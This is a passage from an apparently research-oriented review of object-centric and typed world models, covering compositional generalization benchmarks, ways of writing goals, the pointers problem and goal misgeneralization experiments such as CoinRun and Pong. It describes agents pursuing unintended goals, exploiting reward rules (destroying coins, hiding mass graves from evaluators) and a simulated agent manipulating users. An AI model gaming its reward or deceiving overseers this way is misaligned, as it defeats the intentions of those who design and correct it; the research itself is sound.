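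The equivariance error is hard to use in practice because, in a deterministic world, even a tiny mistake in the predicted state gives the maximum error of 1. Zhao and colleagues therefore measure how much accuracy drops from training scenes to new ones. No combination of objects may appear in both training and testing, but every object must appear in training, and objects should be about equally common in both.

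One way to guarantee the symmetry is to give the network a slot for every object in the library, including absent ones. This takes a lot of memory, because the network has to process every pair of slots. The researchers' model, HOWM, has slots only for the objects in the scene, plus one for the background. These slots have no fixed order, so HOWM learns to match each action to the slot of the object it controls.

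The table shows how well three models predicted five steps ahead in new scenes, each containing five simple shapes. The score is based on how highly the true outcome ranks among other possible outcomes. It is 100 if the true outcome always ranks first, and each second place counts half as much as a first place.

| Library size | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible sets of five objects | 1 | 252 | 15,504 | 142,506 |
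| One slot per library object | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | out of memory |
| HOWM | 92.3 | 84.2 | 75.1 | 81.8 |
| Five slots, no learned matching | 99.9 | 43.7 | 32.2 | 29.4 |

With a library of five objects, every scene contains the same objects, so the first column doesn't test new combinations. With larger libraries, the model without learned matching still scored 100 on its training scenes. It had apparently memorized which action moved which object in each scene, and this didn't help it in new scenes.

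HOWM did much better after training on 100 scenes, a tiny fraction of the possible sets in the two largest libraries. Its one-step predictions scored at least 98.5, so most of the drop in its score came from errors that built up over several steps. Rush Hour was harder. HOWM's five-step score fell to 63.2 with 10 cars and 65.3 with 20, while a model with a slot for every car still scored 99.8.

However, this symmetry treats all objects in the library as a single type. In the grid game, a key should be interchangeable with another key but not with a wall. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one class of object and a fixed number of objects per scene. They also didn't test whether an agent could plan with the model.

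### CompoSuite: 256 robot tasks from 16 parts

*CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for agents that must act as well as predict. Each of its 256 tasks combines one of four simulated robot arms, one of four objects, one of four obstacle settings (including no obstacle) and one of four objectives. In one task, an arm must reach around a wall, pick up a dumbbell and put it in a bin.

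The parts differ enough that copying a policy from a similar task will rarely work. A gripper can pick up the box from above, but it has to hold the dumbbell by its bar. Two of the obstacles, a wall and a doorway, stand in the same place but block opposite parts of the space.

CompoSuite gives the agent the parts of each task, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. It receives the positions of the object, obstacle and goal as numbers, and for multi-task training it can also receive a 16-digit code that identifies the arm, object, obstacle and objective. CompoSuite therefore tests whether an agent can combine skills when it is told which ones it needs. The schema network's *Breakout* results had a similar limitation, because a program supplied the entities to the network.

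Researchers have split the 256 tasks in several ways:

- The standard split in the 2023 version of *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* has 224 training tasks and 32 held-out ones. Every task has 12 neighbors that differ from it in one part, and under a random split an average of 10.5 of a held-out task's neighbors are in training.
- A harder split in the same paper has 56 training tasks, only one of which uses a chosen part, such as a particular arm. The test is the other 63 tasks with that part.
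- *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) holds out all 16 tasks that combine the Panda arm with the wall in front of the object. The agent sees both in training, but never together.

Early results were poor. Mendez and colleagues found that existing methods did not fully exploit the shared parts, even when the network had a separate module for each part. Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues (2022) then tested methods that learn only from recorded data. These methods learned the training tasks to some extent but failed to generalize to unseen combinations.

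In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) eventually solved nearly all of their held-out tasks. Their system learns to generate transitions, each with a state, action, reward and next state, though it doesn't plan with a world model. It has a separate encoder for each arm, object, obstacle and objective, and a transformer learns how they interact. After training on data from the Jaco arm with a box and the Panda arm with a plate, it can generate artificial data for the Jaco arm with a plate.

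The system then trains a policy on the artificial data and tests it on the held-out task in the simulator. If the policy succeeds often enough, the system adds the data to its training set and repeats the process. The result is impressive, but only the first round is strictly zero-shot, because later rounds use performance on the held-out tasks to decide which data to keep.

### CausalWorld: new values and new combinations

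In *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), a simulated three-fingered robot must build shapes from blocks. The eight families of tasks range from pushing one block to building complex structures. Experimenters have finer control because they can change each block's mass, size, color and position separately, along with properties such as friction and gravity.

Each property has two ranges of values, A and B. For example, blocks weigh 15 to 45 grams in range A and 45 to 100 grams in range B. Training on A and testing on B mostly measures extrapolation to new values rather than compositional generalization. The same controls also allow a compositional split, in which an agent trains with light, large blocks and heavy, small ones, then is tested with blocks that are both heavy and large.

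The researchers used three standard algorithms without world models to train 180 agents on four families of tasks. Each agent's score was the share of the goal shape that its blocks filled. Agents learned to push, pick up and place a single block, but none learned to stack two. Their stacking scores stayed below 0.5, which suggests that they only pushed the lower block into position.

Each family of tasks had 12 tests. In the pushing tasks, agents trained with one fixed goal position did badly when the goal moved, while agents trained with varied goals did well. But when every property changed between episodes, the agents learned no useful skill, even after 100 million steps. They couldn't observe all the properties that changed, so there may have been no single strategy that worked in every episode.

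### More objects, longer tasks

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* tests its agent, FIOC-WM, on several kinds of new combinations. In one test, agents trained with three objects on a robot's table and then had to handle six or eight. EIT, a competing agent, represents objects separately but has no world model.

| Success rate (percent) | 3 objects (training) | 6 objects | 8 objects |
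|---|---|---|---|
| FIOC-WM | 93 | 81 | 70 |
| EIT | 94 | 77 | 62 |
| TD-MPC2 | 97 | 62 | 53 |
| DreamerV3 | 96 | 54 | 44 |

Both object-centric agents generalized much better than the other two. EIT has no world model but did nearly as well as FIOC-WM, which suggests that representing objects separately accounts for most of this advantage.

Even an agent that generalizes perfectly would succeed less often with more objects if it had to move all of them, because the task would be longer. An agent that moves three objects successfully 93 percent of the time, with the same chance of success for each, would move six successfully 86 percent of the time and eight 82 percent. FIOC-WM fell below both figures, so the extra objects probably also made each step less reliable.

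In another test, agents learned to push two blocks and to flip two switches as separate tasks, then had to push two blocks and flip three switches in one task. They received a separate reward for each part of the new task to make its structure clear. FIOC-WM succeeded 81 percent of the time, EIT 73 percent and DreamerV3 66 percent.

Other comparisons are less well controlled. On Libero, the test with new objects included a million steps of further training, so it wasn't zero-shot. FIOC-WM also learned its world model from data collected by trained DreamerV3 policies. With data from random actions instead, its success on the Libero test fell from 70 to 48 percent, below DreamerV3's 58. The number of slots was also set according to the number of objects, which the model would otherwise have to infer.

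### Slots and dense image encoders

*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, by Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (February 2026), reports a more controlled comparison that uses questions about still images instead of a robot. It compares DINOv2, a widely used image encoder, with DINOSAURv2, which uses slot attention to compress DINOv2's output into seven slots. DINOv2 is a dense encoder, meaning that its 256 vectors per image describe small patches instead of objects. A second network answers the questions from either encoder's output.

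CLEVRTex, one of the three artificial worlds, has 192 possible objects, each with a shape, a size and a material. The researchers held out 20 percent of the objects for testing. They trained on scenes with the other 80 percent (the easy split), with 40 percent (medium) or with 20 percent (hard), always using 40,000 images.

| Accuracy on held-out objects (percent) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
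| Dense encoder, small answering network | 69.5 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Slots, small answering network | 76.5 | 71.1 | 55.6 |
| Dense encoder, large answering network | 85.4 | 70.3 | 55.4 |
| Slots, large answering network | 82.5 | 73.3 | 55.5 |

With the small answering network, slots were clearly better. With the large one, the dense encoder scored higher on the easy split and the two were almost tied on the hard one. The pattern was similar in the other two worlds, although slots had a much smaller advantage with the small network. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior on harder splits, but with the large network, slots led by at most 0.4 points on those splits.

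Slots also needed less computation and fewer images. On the easy split of Super-CLEVR, another world, the dense encoder needed 1.5 times as much computation to match the slots' best score, and with three times as much it finished 3.5 points ahead. These figures include the computation used by the answering network but not that used to train the slots. On the easy split of MOVi-C, the third world, the dense encoder overtook the slots only with the large network and all 40,000 images.

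The benefit seems to come from how slot attention groups the image, not just from using fewer vectors. When DINOv2's output was compressed into seven vectors with ordinary k-means clustering, the small network's accuracy on the easy CLEVRTex split fell by 16.5 points.

Even a perfect description of the objects didn't guarantee generalization. One answering network that was given the true properties of every object scored almost 100 percent on held-out objects after training on the easy CLEVRTex split, but below 80 percent after training on the hard one. Variety in the training data mattered more than the number of images. Training on about 16,000 images from the easy split usually worked at least as well as training on 40,000 from the medium one.

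Super-CLEVR also shows that a split between familiar and held-out objects can fail to test generalization. At first, the models did as well on held-out objects as on familiar ones, probably because many of the properties that distinguished the objects didn't matter for the questions. Super-CLEVR had to cut the training objects to 10, 5 and 1 percent of the total to make the test hard enough.

### Same score, different goals

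All these tests measure either predictions or task success, and neither is enough to identify which goal an agent has learned. In CompoSuite's pick-and-place tasks, for example, the object always starts in the left bin and the agent must move it to the right one. An agent that learned "put the object in the target bin" could score the same as one that learned "move the object to the right", even on held-out combinations of arm, object and obstacle.

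Mendez and colleagues ruled out one unintended way to succeed at a push task, carrying the object to the goal, by ending the task if the robot lifts the object more than slightly. To test whether the robot has learned to find the target bin or only to move right, they would also have to swap the bins.

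## Stating a goal in a typed model, and finding what it refers to

In a typed world model, "put the object in the target bin" and "move the object to the right" are different reward rules, so anyone who can read the rule can tell which goal the agent has. But a rule about bins is only useful if the model's type "bin" covers the things people call bins, and someone has to check this if the agent learned its own types.

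### Four ways to write a goal about coins

Suppose a level contains an agent, a door and several coins, and a designer wants the agent to touch coins. The designer could write the goal in at least four ways.

| The goal is about | Example | The agent earns 1 when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind | Touch any coin | it touches some x with type(x) = coin | The model classifies a bottle cap as a coin |
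| An instance | Touch this coin | it touches object 17 | The model loses track and gives the number 17 to another coin |
| A description | Touch the coin nearest the door | it touches the coin x with the smallest distance(x, door) | The agent changes which coin is nearest |
| All instances | Collect every coin | every x with type(x) = coin is collected | The coins get destroyed |

A goal about a kind of object, such as coins, carries over to new levels unchanged because it applies to whatever coins are there. Every coin satisfies the goal equally well, and if coins stay in place after the agent touches them, the agent can earn the reward repeatedly from a single coin.

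A goal about a particular instance requires the model to track that object over time. *iSEE* (2026) presents a method that can return an object to its slot even after a long time out of sight. However, while the object is hidden, its slot can bind to another that looks similar. An agent with the goal of touching object 17, a coin, would then go to the wrong coin, and its reward rule would register a success.

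When a goal identifies an object by description, the designer also has to decide when the agent works out which object fits. Suppose the target is "the coin nearest the door", and coin A is three tiles from the door while coin B is five. If the agent picks the target once at the start, it stays A. If the agent picks again at every step, it can make B the target by pushing A three tiles farther from the door, which would be a good plan if B were easier to reach.

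The goal "every coin is collected" is also true of a level without coins, so an agent could achieve it by pushing the coins into lava. The goal would also appear to be met if the agent's model failed to recognize the coins. A reward of 1 per collected coin avoids both problems, but it gives the agent a reason to make more coins if it can.

### The argument for types

In Richens and colleagues' proof, a goal specifies a set of states for the agent to reach. If the goal is to be on a coin, that set contains 1,225 of the 15,625 possible combinations of positions on a 5 by 5 grid with two coins, and 45,025 of 390,625 with three coins. A typed model replaces these lists of states with one line saying that the agent is on a coin. As with a reward schema, an observer can read the target from that line and a designer can edit it. The line also applies to new coins without being changed.

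*An introduction to modular induction* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument with diamonds. Suppose a designer could write a function, mass_of_diamonds(world), that takes the modeled state of the world and returns the amount of diamond in it. With a second function that predicts the next state after each action, a planner could search for the actions that lead to the most diamond. The agent would gain nothing by filling its camera's view with photographs of diamonds, because the function measures diamonds in the modeled world, not in the agent's observations. The post uses the example to show that the agent would pursue the goal as written, and doesn't recommend the goal itself, which would be fatal for people.

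The hard part is writing mass_of_diamonds, which has to identify the diamonds in the model. In an OO-MDP, the designer defines the classes, so their intended meanings are at least clear. AXIOM creates its own types, and after the color change in *Explode*, a goal about the bucket's type would have applied to the bomber.

### Two models, two meanings of "diamond"

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), describes a more basic difficulty called the pointers problem. People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees and other people, not about the light that reaches their eyes. Wentworth represents a person as choosing the action a that maximizes

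E[u(X) | do(a)],

where X is the set of variables in the person's own model of the world and u says how good each outcome is. The problem is to find out which variables in the world, or in a machine's model of it, correspond to those in X.

Sometimes a goal refers to something that doesn't exist. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts. Even when the goal refers to something real, a machine may match it to the wrong thing. Suppose the machine learns what people want by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world lower if they see a mass grave in the pictures, but they can't object to one they don't see. The machine may therefore learn to keep mass graves out of the pictures instead of preventing them.

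Behavior alone can't show whether an agent's goal is about hidden facts or about its observations. For any goal about hidden facts, one can calculate its expected value given each observation and action. An agent that maximized this number directly would behave exactly like one that cared about the facts. The difference matters when a designer transfers the goal to a machine with better information, because that information may show that the observations are misleading.

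One possible reply is that a capable machine will understand the word "diamond" anyway. A commenter on the modular induction post suggests writing the goal in a language model's system prompt, and expects the approximation to improve as models do. This is a practical way to instruct an agent, but a model can understand a concept without pursuing it, and an observer can't tell from that understanding which part of the model represents the concept.

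The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* calls this last difficulty "unknown representation". A designer may know exactly what diamond is (carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms) but not how to find it in an agent's model. The article's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with vast computing power that considers every program that could predict its observations. The designer knows what a program's predictions mean because they describe what the agent's camera will show. The rest of the program could represent diamonds in any form, or not at all.

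The designer could avoid this problem by choosing the representation in advance. In Arbital's version, the model consists of atoms, each with a type number and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, and the goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. This goal is easy to read, but a model built from indivisible atoms can't directly represent real atoms, which have parts. The agent could end up pursuing diamonds in an imaginary world that fits its model.

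If the agent learns its own representation, the designer has to search it for the concept the goal refers to. The modular induction post suggests showing the agent three diamonds and checking which of its concepts activate, but says this probably isn't reliable. The diamonds might also activate "gemstone" or "small transparent object".

*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) offers a partial method for models that use slots. It trains a linear predictor on each slot to measure how well that slot alone predicts the agent's actions. The useful information was concentrated in one slot when the model had up to eight, and in two when it had more. Policies trained by imitation had any success only when they used the highest-ranked slots. But a slot that predicts actions well may describe the robot's own arm rather than the goal, and the slot for a coin that sits still until the end could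 score badly even if the agent is heading for it.

### When slots provably match objects

A model that doesn't separate objects correctly can't sort them into the right types. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that a model can learn to separate them without labels under certain conditions. They treat an image as x = f(z₁, …, z_K), where zₖ contains the numbers that describe object k and f draws the scene. The proof assumes that:

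- f is smooth and invertible, so the image determines the scene exactly
- each pixel depends on at most one object
- no object consists of independent parts
- the learned model is also smooth and invertible, lets each pixel depend on at most one slot, and uses as many numbers in total as the true description.

The third assumption has a precise form. If the pixels of an object are divided into two groups, S₁ and S₂, then

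rank J(S₁ ∪ S₂) < rank J(S₁) + rank J(S₂),

where J(S) is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in S with respect to the object's description. This means that describing the two parts together takes fewer numbers than describing them separately, because they share some information, such as a color.

Under these assumptions, every learned slot equals hₖ(zₖ) for exactly one object k, where hₖ is an unknown invertible function. Each slot therefore describes one whole object and nothing else, but the order of the slots and the way each slot encodes its object are arbitrary.

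The proof works by counting how many numbers each slot can hold. Suppose a key takes three numbers to describe, and so does a door. Half of either object takes two, because its two halves share one. A slot containing half the key and half the door would need four numbers, but it has room for only three. The extra information would have to go into another slot, so some pixels would depend on two slots, which the model doesn't allow.

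In tests on artificial data, models that came close to meeting the conditions recovered the true objects. Brady and colleagues also tested slot attention and two other existing methods on images of two to four simple shapes, and the models that came closer to meeting the conditions generally matched the objects better. But these models had 16 numbers per slot for objects with only five properties, and their slots seemed to contain extra information about other objects. A reward predictor that reads the coin's slot could therefore respond partly to a wall. Reflections, transparent objects and overlapping edges in real images also break the assumption about pixels.

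Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed that assumption. They require only that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. For example, nobody can move the front half of a car without the back half and still have a car, but moving the whole car leaves the street intact. The most general case they proved allows

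f(z) = Σₖ fₖ(zₖ) + Σ cᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are properties of two different objects, so one object can affect how another looks in a limited way.

They also proved a result about compositional generalization. If the model separates the objects in its training scenes, and both f and the model obey the limit on interactions everywhere, then the model also separates the objects in every new combination. They did not test this, and they say enforcing the limit outside the training data is a separate practical problem. On CLEVR6, adding two penalties raised a transformer's score for keeping each pixel to one slot from 54.8 to 83.8 percent. Slot attention with a decoder that draws each slot separately scored 95.3 percent.

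*LinSlot* (2026) extends this kind of result to the attributes within a slot. It proves that a model can recover the attributes up to order, scale and offset if the slot is a piecewise linear function of the attributes plus random noise and each attribute follows a mixture of Gaussians. A number in the slot might then track an object's width, but an observer would still have to find out which number and in what units.

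None of these theorems gives the model a set of object types. In Locatello and colleagues' slot attention, slot 2 may contain a coin in one image and a wall in the next. The model would still have to group the objects into types. Nine kinds of object, such as cubes, balls and rings in three colors, can be grouped in 21,147 ways, including by shape and by color, and the theorems give no reason to prefer any one of them. People's categories may also depend on facts that no image shows, such as whether a coin is counterfeit.

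Separating the objects also doesn't reveal which of them causes the reward. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports a consistent lack of empirical evidence that object-centric methods help identify causal mechanisms.

The theorems also require varied training data. The 2023 theorem assumes that every combination of properties can occur. The 2024 theorem requires less, but each property still has to vary at least slightly while the others stay fixed. If a coin is always at the right-hand edge in the training data, neither theorem guarantees anything about what the model will do when the coin appears elsewhere.

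### A coin that is always on the right

The same lack of variety makes it hard to learn the right goal, even with perfect objects and types. One example is a corridor of ten tiles, a much simplified version of the platform game CoinRun. Every training level has a coin on tile 9 and a wall on tile 10. The agent starts on tile 1, walks right and earns a reward of 1 when it reaches tile 9, which ends the level.

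The agent, the coin and the wall could each be on any of ten tiles, which gives 1,000 states. The agent sees only nine of these in training, eight without a reward and one with a reward. If it stores rewards in a table with a 0 or a 1 for each state, there are 2⁹⁹¹ (about 2 × 10²⁹⁸) ways to fill in the other 991 entries, and all of them fit the training data equally well.

Now suppose a typed model can express the reward only in terms of three conditions: the agent is touching a coin, it is next to a wall, or it is on tile 9. These can be true or false in eight combinations. In training, all three are false until the last step, when they all become true. This settles two of the eight combinations and leaves six open, so 2⁶ = 64 reward rules fit. They include:

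- touch a coin
- stand next to a wall
- stand on tile 9
- touch a coin while next to a wall
- touch a coin or stand next to a wall.

Types have shortened the list enormously, but they don't narrow it to one rule. A preference for simple rules leaves the first three, which are equally simple. In training, an agent planning with any of the 64 would walk straight to tile 9.

The list is short only because the vocabulary is small. Suppose coins disappear when the agent touches them, and the model can also express "no coins are left". This condition becomes true at the same moment as the others, so there are now 16 combinations. Training settles only two of them, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit. But with a small vocabulary, the intended goal may not be on the list. If the designer wants only gold coins and the model doesn't distinguish metals, no rule will be right.

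One level with a different layout narrows down the goal much more. Suppose the coin is on tile 2, the wall is still on tile 10 and the agent starts on tile 5. The agent walks right to tile 9 and earns nothing, then walks back to the coin and earns 1. This settles two more combinations of conditions. With the original three conditions, 16 rules still fit, but "touch a coin" is the only one with a single condition. Richens and colleagues note that observers inferring a goal from behavior also need variety, since they can fully determine an agent's reward function only if they know its optimal policy in several environments.

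Types help more if the designer writes the goal directly, because the agent doesn't have to infer "touch a coin" from its rewards. If it does infer the goal, an observer can at least check the rule it learned, as with schema networks.

### Can people read a whole world model?

Richens and colleagues prove that capable, general agents contain a world model, but their proof doesn't show that the model has types. Neither does *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, which extends the result to agents that choose some of their actions at random. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't show how the agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it.

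In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes building a world model that people can read, without an agent attached. People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they can understand an economy or a large computer program by studying one part at a time. Ruthenis concludes from this that the world has a layered structure, and that its shortest complete description would have one too, because it would store only once whatever several parts share. Such a model would presumably have types. If it classified a new object as a fruit, for example, the object would inherit properties such as taste and calorie content.

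The shortest description might be in a code nobody understands, so Ruthenis would measure its length in a readable language such as Python. The description could still define its own language, but building that language up in simple steps should take less space than listing every weight of a neural network. Ruthenis accepts that earlier symbolic systems learned badly and attributes this to the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures. Learning could therefore work differently, as long as its output is symbolic.

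The modular induction post tried to turn a similar idea into a precise procedure but failed. The first version of the procedure compresses patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. It stores each repeated pattern once and points to it wherever it appears. This may work for exact copies, but there are four ways to build a pattern called a beehive with tail, and the procedure can't recognize them as one type.

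The second version allows instances to differ. Each type has a prototype P, and its cost is

K(P) + Σᵢ [K(Iᵢ | P) + cᵢ],

where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that produces P, K(Iᵢ | P) is the length of the shortest program that turns P into instance i, and cᵢ covers details such as location. The cheapest solution turns out to have a single type with a single instance, the entire world, because one big program can share code more efficiently than several small ones. A third version limits the length of each function but lets functions call one another. A few short functions could then combine into a general-purpose computer, which again allows one program to describe everything.

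The second failure is a serious problem for Ruthenis's argument, because it suggests that the shortest description of the world needn't come in separate, readable parts. A commenter on the post replies that the big program would still contain something like reusable functions. They would let an AI system learn as usual, then look for its concepts with sparse autoencoders, which split a neural network's activity into separate features. This may well be more practical, but it brings back the problem of unknown representation, since someone still has to establish which feature means "diamond".

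Even a successful procedure might not find every concept people need. The post is fairly optimistic that different learners will arrive at the same physical concepts, such as diamond, but is not optimistic about abstract ones, such as friendship or deferring to human programmers.

Commenters on Ruthenis's agenda raised other objections. One argued that the world has endless things to learn about, down to the wrinkles in shirts, so a learner needs its own goals to decide what matters. Ruthenis replied that people could decide this by choosing the training data. Another thought the plan would require a revolution in program induction (automatically constructing programs from examples) and saw no clear advantage over decades of existing work. Ruthenis expects to use tools from other fields but reserved the detailed argument for private messages.

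A third commenter cited Shane Legg's 2006 theorem that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis answered that something complex can still be easy to navigate, like Wikipedia. That is a good answer because the theorem is about total length, not organization, but it doesn't show that a powerful world model would be organized this way.

The last objection is that an accurate model of the world has to include the agents in it, and a simulated agent might try to manipulate whoever uses the model. Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the training data, for example by modeling only physics or biology. But such a model would also lack people, so it couldn't be used to state goals about them.

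Language models can write readable world models for small puzzle games, which somewhat weakens the second objection. But readable code doesn't have to be organized by type, and in the one game where Courtis and colleagues tested organizing it that way, OPINE-World's predictions were worse.

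## Whether agents pursue the object they were meant to pursue

If the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of a level, many goals fit an agent's training equally well. Experiments with video games show that agents often learn a wrong one. Giving an agent objects and relations as input doesn't prevent this, although in one well-studied case it helped people find the mistake. Nearly all the evidence comes from agents that don't plan with a world model, so it bears only indirectly on typed planners.

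### CoinRun with the coin moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. They distinguish two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar setting. If its capabilities don't generalize, it gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. This can happen even if the designer wrote the reward function perfectly.

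Their main experiment used CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers used PPO to train agents from pixels on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

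Some of the moved coins lay in the agent's path, so even an agent that couldn't see coins would have picked up a few. The researchers estimated how often such an agent would miss the coin and found that theirs missed it less often. Coins had some influence on where their agent went, but not much.

Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test when it had been placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels (2,000 of 100,000), and a larger share of such levels helped further. The 2 percent was enough to change what the agents learned even though an agent that missed every moved coin and reached all the others would still have earned 98 percent of the maximum reward.

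A wider range of positions doesn't always help so quickly. In a second game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region with each experiment. Agents found the cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because going to the upper right is still a fairly good strategy when the cheese is always near that corner, whereas in CoinRun an agent that runs to the end of a level gets nothing if the coin is at the start.

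Another remedy is to ask a person which goal the agent should pursue. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI reported in 2023 that their agent ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) had solved the CoinRun problem without any reward information from the levels with moved coins. A person made a single choice among the goals that fit the training rewards, which supplied the information missing from the training levels. The method works only if the intended goal is one of the options.

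### Right, the wall or the coin?

An agent that runs to the end of every level might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so it wasn't heading for the wall.

However, PPO trains a value network, or critic, alongside the policy network, and the two had learned different things. The policy chooses actions, while the critic estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. On 950 images from different parts of the game, the critic gave its highest values at the end of the level, and adding a coin to the image made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the agent went through the wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. So the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, while the policy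 kept moving right, and neither had learned to pursue the coin.

This complicates the search for a goal target, because one agent can contain two candidates. An observer who read only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. This agent didn't, but a planner that used the critic's estimates to compare imagined futures might well have stopped there.

Two more of the experiments involved objects instead of positions. In one, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding trials in which it got stuck or had to cross the line to reach the gem, it chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. It had apparently learned to look for something yellow. Nothing in its training contradicted this, because every line it had seen was yellow. The same ambiguity would arise in a model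 that sorts objects into types, since it could group the red line with the yellow one by shape or the gem with the yellow line by color.

The other experiment resembles the grid game with keys and a door. The agent collected keys and used each one to open a chest, but only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed what it was carrying. The agent seems to have been pursuing anything that looked like a key.

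Keys were only correlated with reward in training, since a key earned nothing until the agent used it to open a chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal if it is simpler than the intended one or comes up more often. An agent collects a key before every chest it opens, so the goal "get keys" offers more frequent feedback than "open chests".

### Telling a wrong goal from a lost skill

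A low score on a changed level doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. Langosco and colleagues therefore compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The path may come from an agent pursuing some reward function R, or from a "device" that reacts mechanically to what is in front of it. The probability of the path under the first explanation is

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is how likely each goal was before anyone saw the path. The probability under the second explanation is a similar sum over devices. If the reward is low and the agent explanation fits better on average, the researchers classify the failure as goal misgeneralization. An observer can then estimate which goal the agent is pursuing, since the probability of each goal given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

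Suppose the observer considers two possible goals in a corridor, the coin and the right-hand end, and assumes that the agent steps toward its goal 90 percent of the time. When the coin is at the right-hand end, both goals predict the same steps, so watching the agent provides no information about which one it has. If the coin is to the agent's left and the agent takes four steps right, the path has a probability of 0.9⁴ if the goal is the right-hand end and 0.1⁴ if it is the coin, so the evidence favors the right-hand end by 6,561 to 1.

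The researchers tested the method on simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They built each path to represent one kind of behavior, so they knew the right answer. The scores below are negative log probabilities, and a lower score means a better explanation.

| Simulated behavior | Score as an agent | Score as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
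| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separated the wandering path from the other three, but it needs a list of possible goals. That list was easy to make here because each goal was a tile. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments such a list is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes infeasible. A typed model could shorten the list by limiting it to goals the model can represent, such as touching a coin, but this might exclude the agent's actual goal.

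### A decision tree that watched the wrong paddle

The agents in these experiments saw only pixels. An agent that receives a list of objects doesn't have to discover the coin, so it might be expected to pursue the coin more reliably. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They developed the SCoBots (short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), whose decisions people can read step by step:

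1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their class, size, color and current and previous positions. In the experiments, this information came from OCAtari, which is almost always right.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations and other features, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. PPO trains a small neural network to choose actions from these numbers, and another algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree.

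The tree makes the decisions during play, so a person who reads it sees the policy itself instead of an explanation added afterwards. The relations make the tree readable. Unlike a neural network, a decision tree can't easily compute a distance from two positions, and without ready-made relations the tree-based agents did worse on six of nine Atari games.

In *Pong*, the researchers followed the tree's decisions on particular frames and found that the agent moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between it and the opponent's paddle. They had expected the agent to respond to the ball's position, which it largely ignored.

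This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. The researchers recorded positions every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up with that paddle is therefore almost always lined up with the ball. The paddle may even be the better guide because, unlike the ball, it doesn't flicker on the screen.

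Importance maps, which highlight the ball and both paddles, had not exposed the shortcut in agents that play from pixels. These maps show which parts of the image affect a decision, but not how. When two objects nearly always move together, an observer needs to know how each one affects the decision.

To confirm what they had read in the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents dropped to about the level of random play. Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could itself hurt performance. A second variation avoids this problem by keeping everything visible and freezing the opponent after it returns the ball. Dillies and colleagues report that agents' performance drops there too.

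The researchers fixed this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training the agent again. It learned to play *Pong* about as well as before, with an average score of 17.5 compared with 17.2. It could also play when the opponent was invisible, which was expected because hiding the opponent no longer changed the agent's input. The similar score is more informative because it shows that the agent didn't need the shortcut. It could win by returning the ball at angles that the opponent had trouble reaching.

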